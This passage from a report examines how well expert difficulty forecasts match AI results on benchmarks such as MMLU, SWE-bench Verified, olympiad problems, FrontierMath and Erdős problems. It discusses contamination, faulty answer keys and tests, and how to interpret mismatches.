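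Paquin and Jain suggest that names add constraints to a STEM problem but help a model recall the answer to a history question. They conclude that MMLU mainly measures the retrieval of facts, and that its STEM and non-STEM parts don't measure a single interchangeable ability. The evidence for the second conclusion is stronger, though the difference between the parts is small. Estimated abilities on the two parts correlate at 0.965, so a model that is good at one is nearly always good at the other. The conclusion about retrieval is weaker because it relies partly on the program's measure of reasoning, which didn't track human difficulty ratings on MATH, a set of competition problems, once question length was taken into account.

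For expert forecasts, the audit is a reason to fit the weights separately in each subject before combining them. A panel might correctly notice that a feature makes physics questions harder but wrongly assume it does the same for law questions. The audit also found that difficulty changes over time. Difficulty estimates from 99 older models and 606 recent ones correlated at 0.832, whereas noise alone would have allowed 0.967. Forecasts that were perfect for one generation of models would therefore be slightly wrong for the next.

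### What a mismatch could mean

When a model's results depart from the forecasts, several explanations usually fit. The tests below are ways to tell them apart.

| Mismatch | Possible explanation | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| Hard item solved | Contamination | Write new items of the same type and rated difficulty, and see whether the solve rate falls |
| | A shortcut | Read the model's attempts, block the shortcut and run the item again |
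| | A lenient grader | Have experts grade the accepted answers without knowing who wrote them |
| | A wrong forecast | Have people of the kind the experts had in mind attempt the item |
| | Real ability | Check that success carries over to new hard items, with shortcuts blocked and experts grading |
| Easy item failed | A broken answer key or faulty tests | Have experts solve the item independently and compare their answers with the key |
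| | Poor prompting or tools | Change the instructions or tools, but keep the budget fixed |
| | Too small a budget | Check whether attempts stop at the limit, then raise it and keep everything else fixed |
| | An uneven ability profile | Set other easy items with the same demand and see whether the failures cluster there |

Explaining a mismatch can take more than one test. If a model solves an item that experts rated as hard, and also solves new items like it, contamination is unlikely, but the experts may have overestimated how hard such items are. Human results can settle whether they did, and can also show whether an "easy" item that the model failed was really easy.

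Expert ratings are useful even when results from a thousand models are available, because they can help reveal wrong answer keys. An item with a wrong key looks very hard, because models that answer it correctly get no credit. Human reviewers had checked 5,984 of the MMLU questions and found errors in 374. Paquin and Jain found that these had an average estimated difficulty of 1.86, compared with −0.10 for the rest. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Cui and colleagues found that about 1% of the questions they tested had flawed reference answers, and that these questions were harder by 3.7 points. On their scale, that makes the odds of a "correct" answer about 40 times lower. Response data alone are not enough to distinguish such an item from a truly difficult one, but an expert's rating of the item as easy is a clue that its key is wrong.

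A fair check would cover surprising failures, surprising successes and a random sample of the items that went as expected. Developers want to know why their model lost points, so they may investigate only the surprising failures. They would then find faults in the evaluation that lower the score but miss those that raise it.

### SWE-bench Verified

All of these problems have come up on SWE-bench Verified. Each task gives an AI system an issue reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The system must edit the code so that it passes a set of tests the system cannot see.

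The time estimates for these tasks predate nearly all of today's models. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three people on each, and that 500 tasks made the final set. Following OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, the developers chose one of four time bands for each task, from under 15 minutes to over four hours. They had already studied the correct solution, so some problems probably looked easier than they were.

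OpenAI used the time bands to interpret a jump in scores. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original SWE-bench and 33.2% on the Verified set. The reviewers could have removed broken tasks, as intended, or just left an easier set. OpenAI found that scores rose within individual time bands, most clearly in the two easiest, which suggests that the review had removed impossible tasks.

Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, reports results for each band on its *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard. The models below all used the same simple set of tools.

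| Model | Under 15 min (194 tasks) | 15 min to 1 hour (261) | 1 to 4 hours (42) | Over 4 hours (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | 14% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT OSS 120B | 46% | 28% | 14% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 48% | 14% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 84% | 65% | 26% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93% | 88% | 74% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 97% | 90% | 100% |

The forecasts predict the weaker models' results well, but the strongest models fail too few tasks for a useful comparison. DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, which scored 96.4%, failed 18 tasks, and none of them was among the 45 that the annotators thought would take over an hour. This is only weak evidence of a reversal, because 18 random failures would miss all 45 of those tasks about 18% of the time. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) describes the same limit for medical questions, where the results of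 a model that answers nearly everything correctly may vary too little to separate easy items from hard ones.

In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) studied 19 coding systems and found 55 tasks that none of them solved. Twelve of these required changing at most ten lines in a single file, and annotators had estimated that each would take under an hour. In one, the plotting library matplotlib doubled an image's resolution each time a user saved and reloaded it on certain screens, and the correct fix was three lines long. The best system found the right file in all twelve cases and edited it in ten, but solved none of them. Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute the failures to gaps in the systems' knowledge and in their understanding of how the parts of a program fit together, which would mean that the systems' abilities are uneven.

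Faulty tests are a serious rival explanation. The twelve tasks had about twice as many tests as similarly small tasks that every system solved, so a correct solution had more chances to fail for an irrelevant reason. When OpenAI set the benchmark aside on 23 February 2026, it published an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that 59.4% of the tasks, about 82, had serious faults in the tests or the description. One task's tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned. Another task described only one of the three bugs its tests covered.

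Estimates of how common these faults are vary a good deal. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, put the share at 5 to 10% of the benchmark, against at least 16% if OpenAI's 82 tasks are all faulty. In a small check by METR (2026), the tests had rejected a valid solution for only one of 27 tasks. The figures partly answer different questions, since a test that could reject a good solution won't necessarily do so in practice. METR's sample was also too small to rule out a rate of nearly 20%. (Mathematics has the same problem, and FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems, has had an error audit of its own.)

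Prompting, tools and token limits also affect scores. With Brand and Denain's tools, one version of DeepSeek-R1 solved 33% of the tasks, while its developer reported 57.6% with different software. Some models couldn't use the tools they were given. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes a February 2026 upgrade that changed the software, the computing environment and the token limits all at once. Scores improved significantly, but the improvement can't be attributed to any one change. Under the new limits, Epoch AI has seen models run out of tokens only in unusual cases, such as getting stuck in a loop, so those limits are unlikely to explain failures there.

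GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description did not specify. In its reasoning, the model wrote that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1, so it had apparently memorised the real change. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies for signs of memorisation. All three could reproduce the human fix or details of the problem text for some tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID.

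This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores. Later results suggest that the effect may be large. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it passed at least about 67 of the roughly 82 that OpenAI considered faulty. It may have remembered what the tests checked for, it may have been good at guessing each project's conventions, or the faults may have been less serious than the reviewers thought. New tasks from unpublished code would help separate memory from the other two explanations.

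An AI system may also be able to copy the human solution from a project's recorded history, so Epoch AI deletes the history that follows each problem report and blocks internet access. The tests are lenient as well as strict, and can pass code that a project's maintainers would reject. METR had four maintainers review 296 AI-written changes without telling them who had written each one. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for the fact that they approved only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had adopted. Some of the rejected changes failed to fix the problem, while others were just badly written. The AI systems had no chance to revise their work in response to comments.

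The forecasts are also imperfect. Engineers who attempted four of the "under 15 minutes" tasks for METR took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are too few to say much about the rest, but a failure on an "easy" task may be unsurprising if the task is harder than forecast.

### Why good agreement is not enough

SWE-bench Verified had both of the faults for which OpenAI later abandoned it, but it would have passed the check easily if an evaluator had looked only at the weaker models' results by time band. Those models' solve rates fell steeply as the time estimates rose.

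Solve rates can fall as estimated time rises even when a benchmark is contaminated. Brand and Denain found that correct solutions averaged 5 changed lines in the shortest time band, 14 in the next and 50 in the one-to-four-hour band. A model that merely recalled solutions would probably recall 5 lines more accurately than 50, so it would solve a smaller share of the longer tasks, as would a model that worked the solutions out. Faulty tests may also leave this pattern intact if they are spread evenly across the bands.

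Predictable results do not show that an evaluation is valid either. The Rasch analysis of SWE-bench Verified predicted held-out results very accurately, and the MMLU difficulties were almost perfectly repeatable, but an item with a wrong answer key also gives repeatable results, because model after model is marked wrong. Zhou and colleagues used their demand scales to compare what 20 benchmarks require with what the benchmarks' designers said they measured. Many lacked a good spread of levels on the intended ability or also required other abilities. The difficulty of items that require other abilities may be quite predictable, even though the score mixes several abilities.

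To find out which ability the order reflects, an evaluator needs items for which the possible explanations predict different results. To distinguish memory from programming skill, the evaluator could use pairs of tasks with the same time estimate and a similar number of lines to change, where one task has been public for years and the other was never published. If a model solves the public tasks far more often, it is relying at least partly on memory, even if its results closely follow the forecasts.

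## What do competition and FrontierMath ratings show?

Mathematical olympiads suit this kind of check because their organisers set new problems every year, so models can't have memorised the solutions, and students attempt the same problems under exam conditions. The best known is the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), to which each country sends up to six school students. They get three problems a day for two days, with four and a half hours each day, and must write full proofs. Graders score each problem from 0 to 7, so the maximum score is 42.

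### How Chen rates olympiad problems

Chen (2025) stresses in *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)* that the MOHS ratings are one coach's opinion. A problem rated 5 is very easy by IMO standards. At 25, members of the strongest teams might start to have trouble. At 40, no country should get full marks, and at 50, which Chen calls "brutal", only about five students or fewer would solve the problem.

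Chen bases his ratings mainly on his experience of solving each problem, but he also looks at how contestants did. He solved the first problem of 2005 immediately, then found that students from top countries had missed it, and gave it a 20. But he doesn't always follow the statistics. The third problem of 2017 had an average score of 0.042 out of 7, but Chen had solved it in a shopping mall without paper. He thinks students ran out of time because the second problem was unexpectedly nasty, so he gave both problems a 40.

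A MOHS rating is therefore partly a judgment and partly a measurement, so it can't be used to test how well Chen predicts students' results. It can still be used to check AI results, because the students' scores don't depend on what models can do.

Some of Chen's rules make sense only for people, so a rating that is right for students could be too high for models. He assumes that students know the standard theorems but not a specialised result that would make the problem trivial. For example, he rated the last problem of 2007 at 50, assuming that students had never met the combinatorial Nullstellensatz, a theorem that is almost certainly in a language model's training data. He also gives higher ratings to problems that need long, error-prone calculations, which may add little difficulty for a model.

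Chen has become sceptical of difficulty ratings. In his blog post *MOHS was a mistake* (vEnhance, 2024), he describes strong students who confidently bet that 75% of contestants had solved a problem and were far off. He attributes most of these errors to ego and to the time it takes to try a problem properly. He advises experienced students to stop using his scale.

### Whether the ratings come first

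Chen's ratings for contests up to 2024 were public by June 2025, so they predate any model released since then. But the problems and their solutions were public too, so those models may have been trained on them. Models can't have been trained on the problems in a new contest, but Chen can't publish ratings until the contest is over, and by then he may know how AI systems did.

It is unclear whether Chen settled his 2025 ratings before he knew how the AI systems had done. The contest took place on 15 and 16 July, Google announced its result on 21 July, and Chen was discussing the AI results on his blog by 29 July. His ratings were in use by 7 August.

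Chen had apparently decided much earlier, before reading any student's work, that problem 3 was far easier than the jury expected. He was one of the problem's graders, who have to solve it themselves before they write the marking scheme. Writing as vEnhance (2025) in *IMO 2024 and 2025*, he recalls starting at 5 a.m. and having a full solution by 6. He normally feels lucky to solve a problem of that rank in four and a half hours.

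The jury's own ordering is a forecast clearly made before the AI results. It usually puts an easy problem at the start of each day (1 and 4), a medium one in the middle (2 and 5) and a hard one at the end (3 and 6). In 2025 it misjudged problem 3. Chen thinks such mistakes happen because the jury has only a few days to work through a shortlist of more than 30 problems. So for this contest, the jury's forecast, which was certainly independent of AI results, was less accurate than the one that may not have been.

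### The 2025 olympiad

Experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved IMO problems 1 to 5 and failed problem 6, scoring 35 points, just enough for a gold medal. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that IMO graders marked Google's proofs. OpenAI's result did not go through the official process. MathArena, which tests models on new contest problems, tried models that were already public, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best.

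| Problem | MOHS | Subject | Google's and OpenAI's experimental models | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Combinatorics and geometry | Solved | Not solved |
| 2 | 20 | Geometry | Solved | Not solved |
| 3 | 25 | Number theory | Solved | Solved |
| 4 | 15 | Number theory | Solved | Large partial credit |
| 5 | 15 | Algebra | Solved | Large partial credit |
| 6 | 50 | Combinatorics | Not solved | Not solved |

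The experimental models' results fit the ratings perfectly, but this is weak evidence. A model that failed one of the six problems at random would fail the highest-rated one a sixth of the time. The second model's results add little because different models tend to struggle with the same problems.

*We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI, uses the ratings to argue that the gold medals revealed little about new abilities. The hardest problem the models solved was rated 25. Two months earlier, Google had announced that its Deep Think system had solved a problem rated 30 from the USAMO, the US national olympiad. In 2024, AlphaProof, a Google system built to write formal proofs, had solved an IMO problem rated 40. The five solved problems were thus no harder than ones AI could already solve. Problem 6 was harder than anything AI had solved, so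 the models' failure on it ruled out only extremely rapid progress.

On this view, the 2025 IMO happened to have no problems of the most informative difficulty. Chen rated none of them from 30 to 45, so the results couldn't show whether the new models had reached that range. Of the 150 problems set between 2000 and 2024, Chen gave 59 a rating in that range, or more than two per contest, and 2001 was the only year without one.

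### Testing Burnham's argument

Burnham made this argument after seeing the models do something he had thought unlikely. Before the contest, Epoch AI published his estimate of a 5% chance that a language model would solve problem 3 or 6, or find a truly creative solution. Calling problem 3 easy afterwards could be a way of explaining away a failed prediction.

The students' results suggest that Problem 3 was easy. A blog post quoted in ilreb's discussion thread *Maxproof* (2026) compared average scores and found that it was by far the easiest third or sixth problem since 2000. The International Mathematical Olympiad's *Results* page lists gold medals for 72 of 630 contestants (11%), although the rules set a target of about one in twelve. The score needed for gold was 35, up from 29 the year before. The results also support Problem 6's rating. According to TBPN Digest's *Human teenagers outscored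 Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the International Math Olympiad* (2025), only six students solved it and 569 scored zero. Forty-six students scored exactly 35 points, the same as the two AI systems.

The argument is weaker where it assumes that a model that can solve a problem rated 30 can also solve one rated 5. Problem 1 had the lowest rating in the contest, but no public model that MathArena tested had solved it. Solvers must find how many of the lines covering a triangular grid of points can be parallel to none of the triangle's sides. A student can solve it by noticing that in any large grid, one of the lines must lie along a side. Removing that line leaves a smaller grid of the same shape, and repeating this reduces the problem to a tiny case.

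The experimental models proved the same step with paragraphs of algebra. Burnham thinks language models lack the spatial intuition to see that the smaller grid has the same shape. He guesses that the experimental models only needed more thinking time to work around this, which would mean they did not have a new ability. But in MathArena's tests, the problem that was easiest for people was among the hardest for models, and the MOHS ratings do not reflect this.

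AlphaProof's results in 2024 show the same mismatch at higher ratings. AlphaProof solved problem 6, which was rated 40 and which nearly all the students failed to solve, by applying the given equation repeatedly in a long case-by-case proof. It failed problem 5, which was rated 35 and which about a third of students solved completely. That problem asks how a snail can cross a grid of hidden monsters in as few attempts as possible, and this repetitive method doesn't seem to work on it. A single rating can't distinguish algebra that a computer can solve through long, repetitive work from combinatorics that needs a new idea.

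The ratings support part of Burnham's conclusion. They show that the contest provided no evidence about the models' performance on problems rated 30 to 45. But they can't show that the models had no new abilities, because they don't rank problems by how hard they are for models. Burnham had to read the proofs to judge that, and most of them took the obvious route. He did credit the models with becoming more reliable, since each had only one submission and produced five proofs without a logical gap.

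Problem 6 remained difficult for some time. The same discussion thread reports that MaxProof, a system described in June 2026, got full marks on problems 1 to 5 but zero on problem 6.

### Epoch AI's combined scale

Six problems are too few for much of a comparison, so Epoch AI put problems from three contests on one scale. For the AIME, it used ratings from Art of Problem Solving, a training company, which bases a question's difficulty on its position in the paper. For the USAMO and IMO, it sorted problems into three levels by their MOHS ratings. To limit contamination, it used nearly all its results from 2025 contests.

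| Level | Problems | Best results |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | AIME questions 1 to 13 | Several models above 95% at each level |
| 6 | AIME questions 14 and 15 (4 problems) | 69%, by GPT-5 |
| 7 | USAMO and IMO, MOHS 5 to 15 (5 problems) | GPT-5 above 67%; the gold-medal models solved all three from the IMO |
| 8 | USAMO and IMO, MOHS 20 to 35 (4 problems) | The gold-medal models solved both from the IMO; xAI reported that Grok 4 Heavy solved the other two |
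| 9 | USAMO and IMO, MOHS 40 to 50 (2 problems) | No model solved either |

Success falls as difficulty rises, from near-perfect scores at the bottom to zero at the top. But Epoch AI attributes the gaps at levels 6 and 7 to unreliability, because at least one model had solved every problem there at least once. The type of task also changes between those levels. AIME questions ask only for a number, while the USAMO and IMO require proofs, which makes their solve rates harder to compare.

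The top of the scale has the least evidence. To add more, Epoch AI gave a public version of Deep Think two problems from the 2024 IMO, ten times each, and it never solved either. One was the snail problem, at level 8, so the perfect record on the four 2025 problems had made that level look easier for models than it is. The other raised the number of level 9 problems to three. Even if those three were a random sample, a model that failed all of them could still be able to solve up to about 63% of such problems, at 95% confidence. AlphaProof had solved the added level 9 problem in 2024, so the zero at level 9 reflects a limit of the language models Epoch AI was tracking, not of all AI systems.

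### Perfect scores in 2026

A year later, the strongest models got perfect scores on the 2026 IMO. *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, a blog post by the coding-tool company Cline, treats those scores as already well known. It also reports Cline's own test, in which DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 out of 42 for 12 cents, one point above the gold cutoff of 29. The graders did not know which model had written each proof.

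There seem to be no published MOHS ratings for the 2026 problems. Chen's *IMO 2026 Solution Notes* (2026), dated the day after the contest, gives solutions but no ratings. Students' scores are the best substitute so far. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) lists the marks of the six UK contestants, whose team came equal eighth out of 117 countries. All six got full marks on problems 1 and 4. Only Alex Chui solved problem 3 or problem 6, and the others scored at most one point on each.

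Six students from one country are a small sample, but the drop in the gold cut-off from 35 to 29 also suggests that the 2026 contest had more than one very hard problem. If so, a perfect score in 2026 is much better evidence of ability on hard problems than solving five of the six problems was in 2025. But cheaper models such as DeepSeek V4 Flash are now more useful for checking difficulty ratings, because they still lose points.

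### How FrontierMath rates its problems

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced a set of hundreds of unpublished problems by more than 60 mathematicians. The set was designed to stay difficult for longer than school contests, and specialists typically need hours or days to solve one problem. Each answer is a number or other mathematical object that a program can check, and the chance of guessing it should be below 1%.

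FrontierMath's problem writers rate each problem on how advanced the necessary background is, how much creativity it takes to find the key ideas, and how long it takes to carry out the solution once those ideas are found. Other mathematicians assess these ratings when they review the problem. The main collection has three tiers of increasing difficulty, and Epoch AI later added a smaller Tier 4 of exceptionally hard problems.

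A problem that needs obscure background may be hard for a mathematician in another field but easier for a model that has read the relevant papers or can look them up, so it helps to rate background separately. But all three ratings describe the intended solution, while the program checks only the final answer. A model that finds the right number by spotting a pattern gets full credit without the creative argument the author had in mind.

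When FrontierMath launched in November 2024, none of six leading models solved more than 2% of the problems. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers said the ones he had looked at "appear to be at a different level of difficulty from IMO problems". Because the models solved so few problems, there was almost nothing to compare with the difficulty ratings.

### Solve rates in 2025

By October 2025, the best score on a single run of Tiers 1 to 3 was 29%. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) also counted the problems that any model had solved on any run, which came to 165 of 290, or 57%. Models had solved a larger share of the problems in the lower tiers than in the higher ones, which is consistent with the ratings.

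The size of that difference depends on how a model is tested. In early 2025, OpenAI reported that its model o3-mini, when told to use a Python tool, solved 32% of the benchmark and 28% of Tier 3, the hardest of the three tiers, so Tier 3 seemed only slightly harder than the whole. When Epoch AI tested o3-mini with its own software, the model solved only 11% overall, and a version of it did much better on Tier 1 than on Tiers 2 and 3. OpenAI's version had far more time to reason. Perhaps extra time helps most on the harder problems, but the two sets of results differed in too many ways to be sure.

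Web access also mattered. ChatGPT Agent, the only system in the comparison that could search the web, solved 14 problems that no other model solved. Epoch AI notes that some FrontierMath problems require adapting obscure knowledge. For those problems, a high background rating may largely reflect how hard it is to know where to look.

The 125 unsolved problems looked very hard. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on the whole set 32 times. The share of problems it had solved at least once rose from 29% after one run to 46% after 32, with each doubling of the runs adding less than the last. Epoch AI then picked ten of the unsolved problems at random and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, but it solved none of them. The problems may have been too hard for GPT-5, but wrong answer keys would also explain the result.

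### The error audit

Wrong keys turned out to be a serious possibility. At launch, a second review of a random sample had found errors in about one problem in 20, and in October 2025 Epoch AI assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious. Then, on 12 June 2026, it released a new version of the benchmark that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page gives the details:

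| | Corrected | Removed | Left in the benchmark | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |

According to the summaries of Epoch AI's posts in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, scores rose across the board after the corrections, while the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. The summaries don't include the size of the increase. The stable ranking is easy to explain, since a wrong answer key lowers the score of every model that can solve the problem. If a fifth of the keys were wrong, for example, a model able to solve 80% of the problems would score about 64% and one able to solve 50% would score about 40%, so both scores would be too low but the better model would still rank first.

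The audit weakens any conclusion about difficulty drawn from the models' earlier failures. In October 2025, Epoch AI guessed that about 20% of the problems were probably too hard for the models of the time. It assumed that repeated runs of all the models would eventually solve at most 70%, and that another 10% had errors. Since 43% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 had errors, errors could account for the whole 20%. But some of the errors may have been harmless, and models may have solved many of the affected problems anyway. Readers can't tell unless Epoch AI publishes how many of the 125 unsolved problems it later corrected.

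Difficulty ratings did little to expose these errors. When models fail a problem rated easy, the failure can point to a bad answer key, but nearly every FrontierMath problem was supposed to be hard, so models' failures were unsurprising. Hard problems are also harder for reviewers to check. The models' answers might have been a better warning. If several models give the same "wrong" answer to a problem, and that answer is almost impossible to guess, the key is worth checking.

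Errors could also create a false match between ratings and results. If they were more common in the higher tiers, solve rates would fall from tier to tier even if the problems were equally hard. Errors were slightly less common in Tier 4 than in Tiers 1 to 3 combined, which is somewhat reassuring. But Epoch AI had to remove 14% of the Tier 4 problems and under 2% of the others, so the faults in Tier 4 may have been more serious. Without separate error rates for Tiers 1, 2 and 3, we can't tell how much of the difference between those tiers was real.

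### How far models have solved Tier 4

In 2025, Tier 4 was as hard as intended. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* newsletter reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of the tier's 48 non-public problems (13%) in one run, and eight across two runs. Errors that Epoch AI had not yet found may have caused some of the failures, but the errors affected 38% of the tier, so most of the failures were probably real.

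Models have since solved nearly all of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 98% for that model. On 43 problems, that means one failure, which is too few to test the ratings against. Epoch AI's description of the corrected benchmark doesn't list model scores, so the figure comes from OpenAI alone.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 non-public problems and their solutions, which could have given its models an unfair advantage. GPT-5 Pro's results don't suggest that it did. Five of the eight problems it solved were among the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld from OpenAI, so it solved a larger share of the problems that OpenAI couldn't see. If GPT-6 Astra's score covers the whole tier, it must have solved all or all but one of the withheld problems that remain, which familiarity with the other problems cannot explain.

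The mathematicians were right that Tier 4 would be very hard for 2025 models, but no one could tell from that how long it would stay hard.

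## Can difficulty be judged in advance for problems nobody has solved?

Unsolved problems are attractive for testing models that now score almost perfectly on older benchmarks. A model can't have memorised a solution that nobody has found, and experts have long tried and failed to solve some of these problems, which is evidence that they are hard. But there is little to check an expert's difficulty forecast against. A forecast for an olympiad problem can be compared with hundreds of students' scores, while the only measurement for an unsolved problem is that nobody has solved it yet.

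The length of time a problem has been open can be a misleading measure of its difficulty, because it doesn't account for how much work people have done on it. For example, two conjectures published in 1970 would both have been open for 56 years. If fifty specialists had spent months on the first and one student had spent an afternoon on the second, there would be good evidence of difficulty only for the first.

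### What "open" means in practice

Much of the evidence concerns questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996). In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began to catalogue these questions on a public website, which listed 1,217 of them by September 2026, 652 still unsolved. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that "open" on the site means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and not found one. A problem can therefore be labelled open even if nobody has tried to solve it.

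Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, examined 700 problems that carried the label. Google's Gemini model checked proposed solutions, and human experts then judged whether those that passed were correct and new. The team found answers to 13 problems. Five seemed to be new arguments that the model had found on its own, and the other eight were already in the literature, including some that the model had rediscovered. The team first counted problem 935 as new, then reclassified it as a rediscovery. Further searching can only reduce the number of new arguments, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) puts it at four.

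Feng and colleagues conclude that these problems had stayed open because of obscurity rather than difficulty. An extreme example is problem 397, one of several for which GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof in January 2026. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, it was a question from the 2012 exam that China used to select school students for its olympiad team.

Feng and colleagues' conclusion covers only the 13 problems they resolved, so it doesn't show that Erdős problems in general are easy. A model working through a long list will naturally solve the neglected problems first, and the other 687 include some of the best-known questions in combinatorics. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that the 13 include literature searches as well as proofs, and that nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open, so 13 out of 700 is not a success rate for proofs.

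The same survey also sorted a wider range of AI work on Erdős problems. In about 60 cases with little human involvement, nobody had found comparable earlier work. In about 25, such work turned up afterwards, and in nearly 40 the AI had built on literature that was known beforehand. So in about half of these cases, the existing literature had either contributed to the AI's work or contained a comparable result. Published answers have turned up for problems in other collections too. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a set of open research problems, dropped a group theory problem after a second review found that the answer was already in print.

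The lack of a solution is weak evidence that a problem is difficult unless somebody knows how hard people have tried to solve it. An expert in the field may know that, which is a good reason to ask one.

### Erdős's prizes

Erdős gave difficulty ratings of a sort by offering money for solutions. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, say the amount reflected how important or difficult he thought a problem was. He died in 1996, so the performance of language models could not have influenced his prizes.

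The size of an Erdős prize is an ambiguous sign of difficulty. A large prize may mean that Erdős expected the problem to be hard, or that he badly wanted the answer to a question that might be fairly easy. Mathematicians have also developed new methods since he set the prizes, so a problem that looked hopeless in 1970 may now need only a standard technique. A problem without a prize isn't necessarily easy, since he may not have got round to offering one.

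A prize also attracts people to a problem through money and publicity, so if a large prize has gone unclaimed for several decades, many people have probably tried and failed to solve the problem. Prizes may therefore be useful even if Erdős was a poor judge of difficulty, because they help identify open problems that were not simply forgotten.

An evaluator could test this by running one model on all the open problems in Bloom's catalogue and comparing its solve rates on problems with large prizes, small prizes and no prize. Ideally, the comparison would exclude problems whose prizes Erdős based on importance, if his writings make that clear.

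### How FrontierMath: Open Problems describes difficulty

In January 2026 Epoch AI extended FrontierMath to questions without known answers. The new set, FrontierMath: Open Problems, began with 14 problems and grew to 50 by the end of July. Working mathematicians propose the problems, usually from their own research, and an editorial board of three mathematicians reviews them. A computer program must be able to check a proposed solution, so most of the problems ask for a specific object or an algorithm.

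The benchmark's problems fall into four tiers of "notability," which Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines by how mathematicians would react to a solution.

| Tier | What a solution would mean | Example from the first 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | At least two independent teams have worked on the problem, which is at least ten years old, but no large research programme treats it as a priority | Construct graphs that improve a bound on certain Ramsey numbers |
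| Solid result | A strong researcher would be happy if their typical work were at this level, but few people outside the subfield would engage with it | Construct a family of surfaces with arbitrarily many singular points |
| Major advance | A typical researcher in a broad area such as number theory would take note and probably learn the outline of the proof | Find a polynomial of degree 23 with a particular symmetry group, M<sub>23</sub> |
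| Breakthrough | A typical mathematician in any field would want to know, and it could be among the year's best results | Give an algorithm that decides whether one crossing change can untie a knot |

These tiers rate importance, not difficulty, although an important problem is often hard, because an easy one would probably have been solved already.

The contributors gave two estimates that bear more directly on difficulty. The first was how many mathematicians had made a serious attempt at the problem, with answers ranging from 2–4 to 50–100. A well-connected specialist may know this number quite accurately, since it is partly a report of past effort. The second was how long the mathematician best suited to the problem would need, working full time, to have a 50% chance of solving it, with answers ranging from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years.

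Contributors generally warned that their time estimates might be "no better than noise". Epoch AI thinks the wide range still provides a little information, which seems right for the extremes. The midpoint of the shortest estimate is roughly two weeks, and the midpoint of the longest is roughly five and a half years. If the first problem took ten times as long as estimated and the second a tenth as long, they would take about 20 and 29 weeks, so their order would still be correct. But errors that large would make the estimates useless for ranking a one-year problem against a two-year one.

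METR could check its estimates for software tasks by timing people. Nobody can check estimates for unsolved problems this way until someone solves the problems, and even then the solver may not be the ideal mathematician the contributor had in mind.

A model's failure is also hard to interpret because some of the problems may be impossible to solve. The object a problem asks for may not exist, or may be too large for the program to check. Epoch AI estimates, from rough guesses about each problem, that at least 10% and probably less than 40% of the problems are impossible for one of these reasons. Models would do worse in the top tier if a larger share of its problems were impossible, even if the solvable ones were no harder.

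Early results matched the expected order of difficulty. Epoch AI tested GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think on the open problems and on easier "warm-up" versions with known solutions. The models could generally solve the warm-ups but made little progress on the open problems, and sometimes gave up after identifying a problem as open. However, they may have seen solutions to the warm-ups in training, and giving up for that reason doesn't show that a model is unable to solve the problem.

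### What has been solved in that collection

The first problem that AI solved came from the lowest tier. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that the problem's contributor, Will Brian, had published the conjecture with Paul Larson in 2019 and had tried and failed several times to prove it. Brian had predicted that a solution would be publishable in a standard specialist journal, and he still thought so after seeing one. Epoch AI, however, removed the problem in July 2026 because it no longer considered the problem notable enough.

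In August, Huang and colleagues solved a problem from the third tier by finding a polynomial with the symmetry group M<sub>23</sub>. They had worked with AI, and one of them said it would be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI contributions. Epoch AI first recorded the solution as human, because it credited AI only when AI had clearly supplied the main ideas. In September it added a third label, "human + AI", for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI but that AI did not solve by itself. It has since applied the label to several problems.

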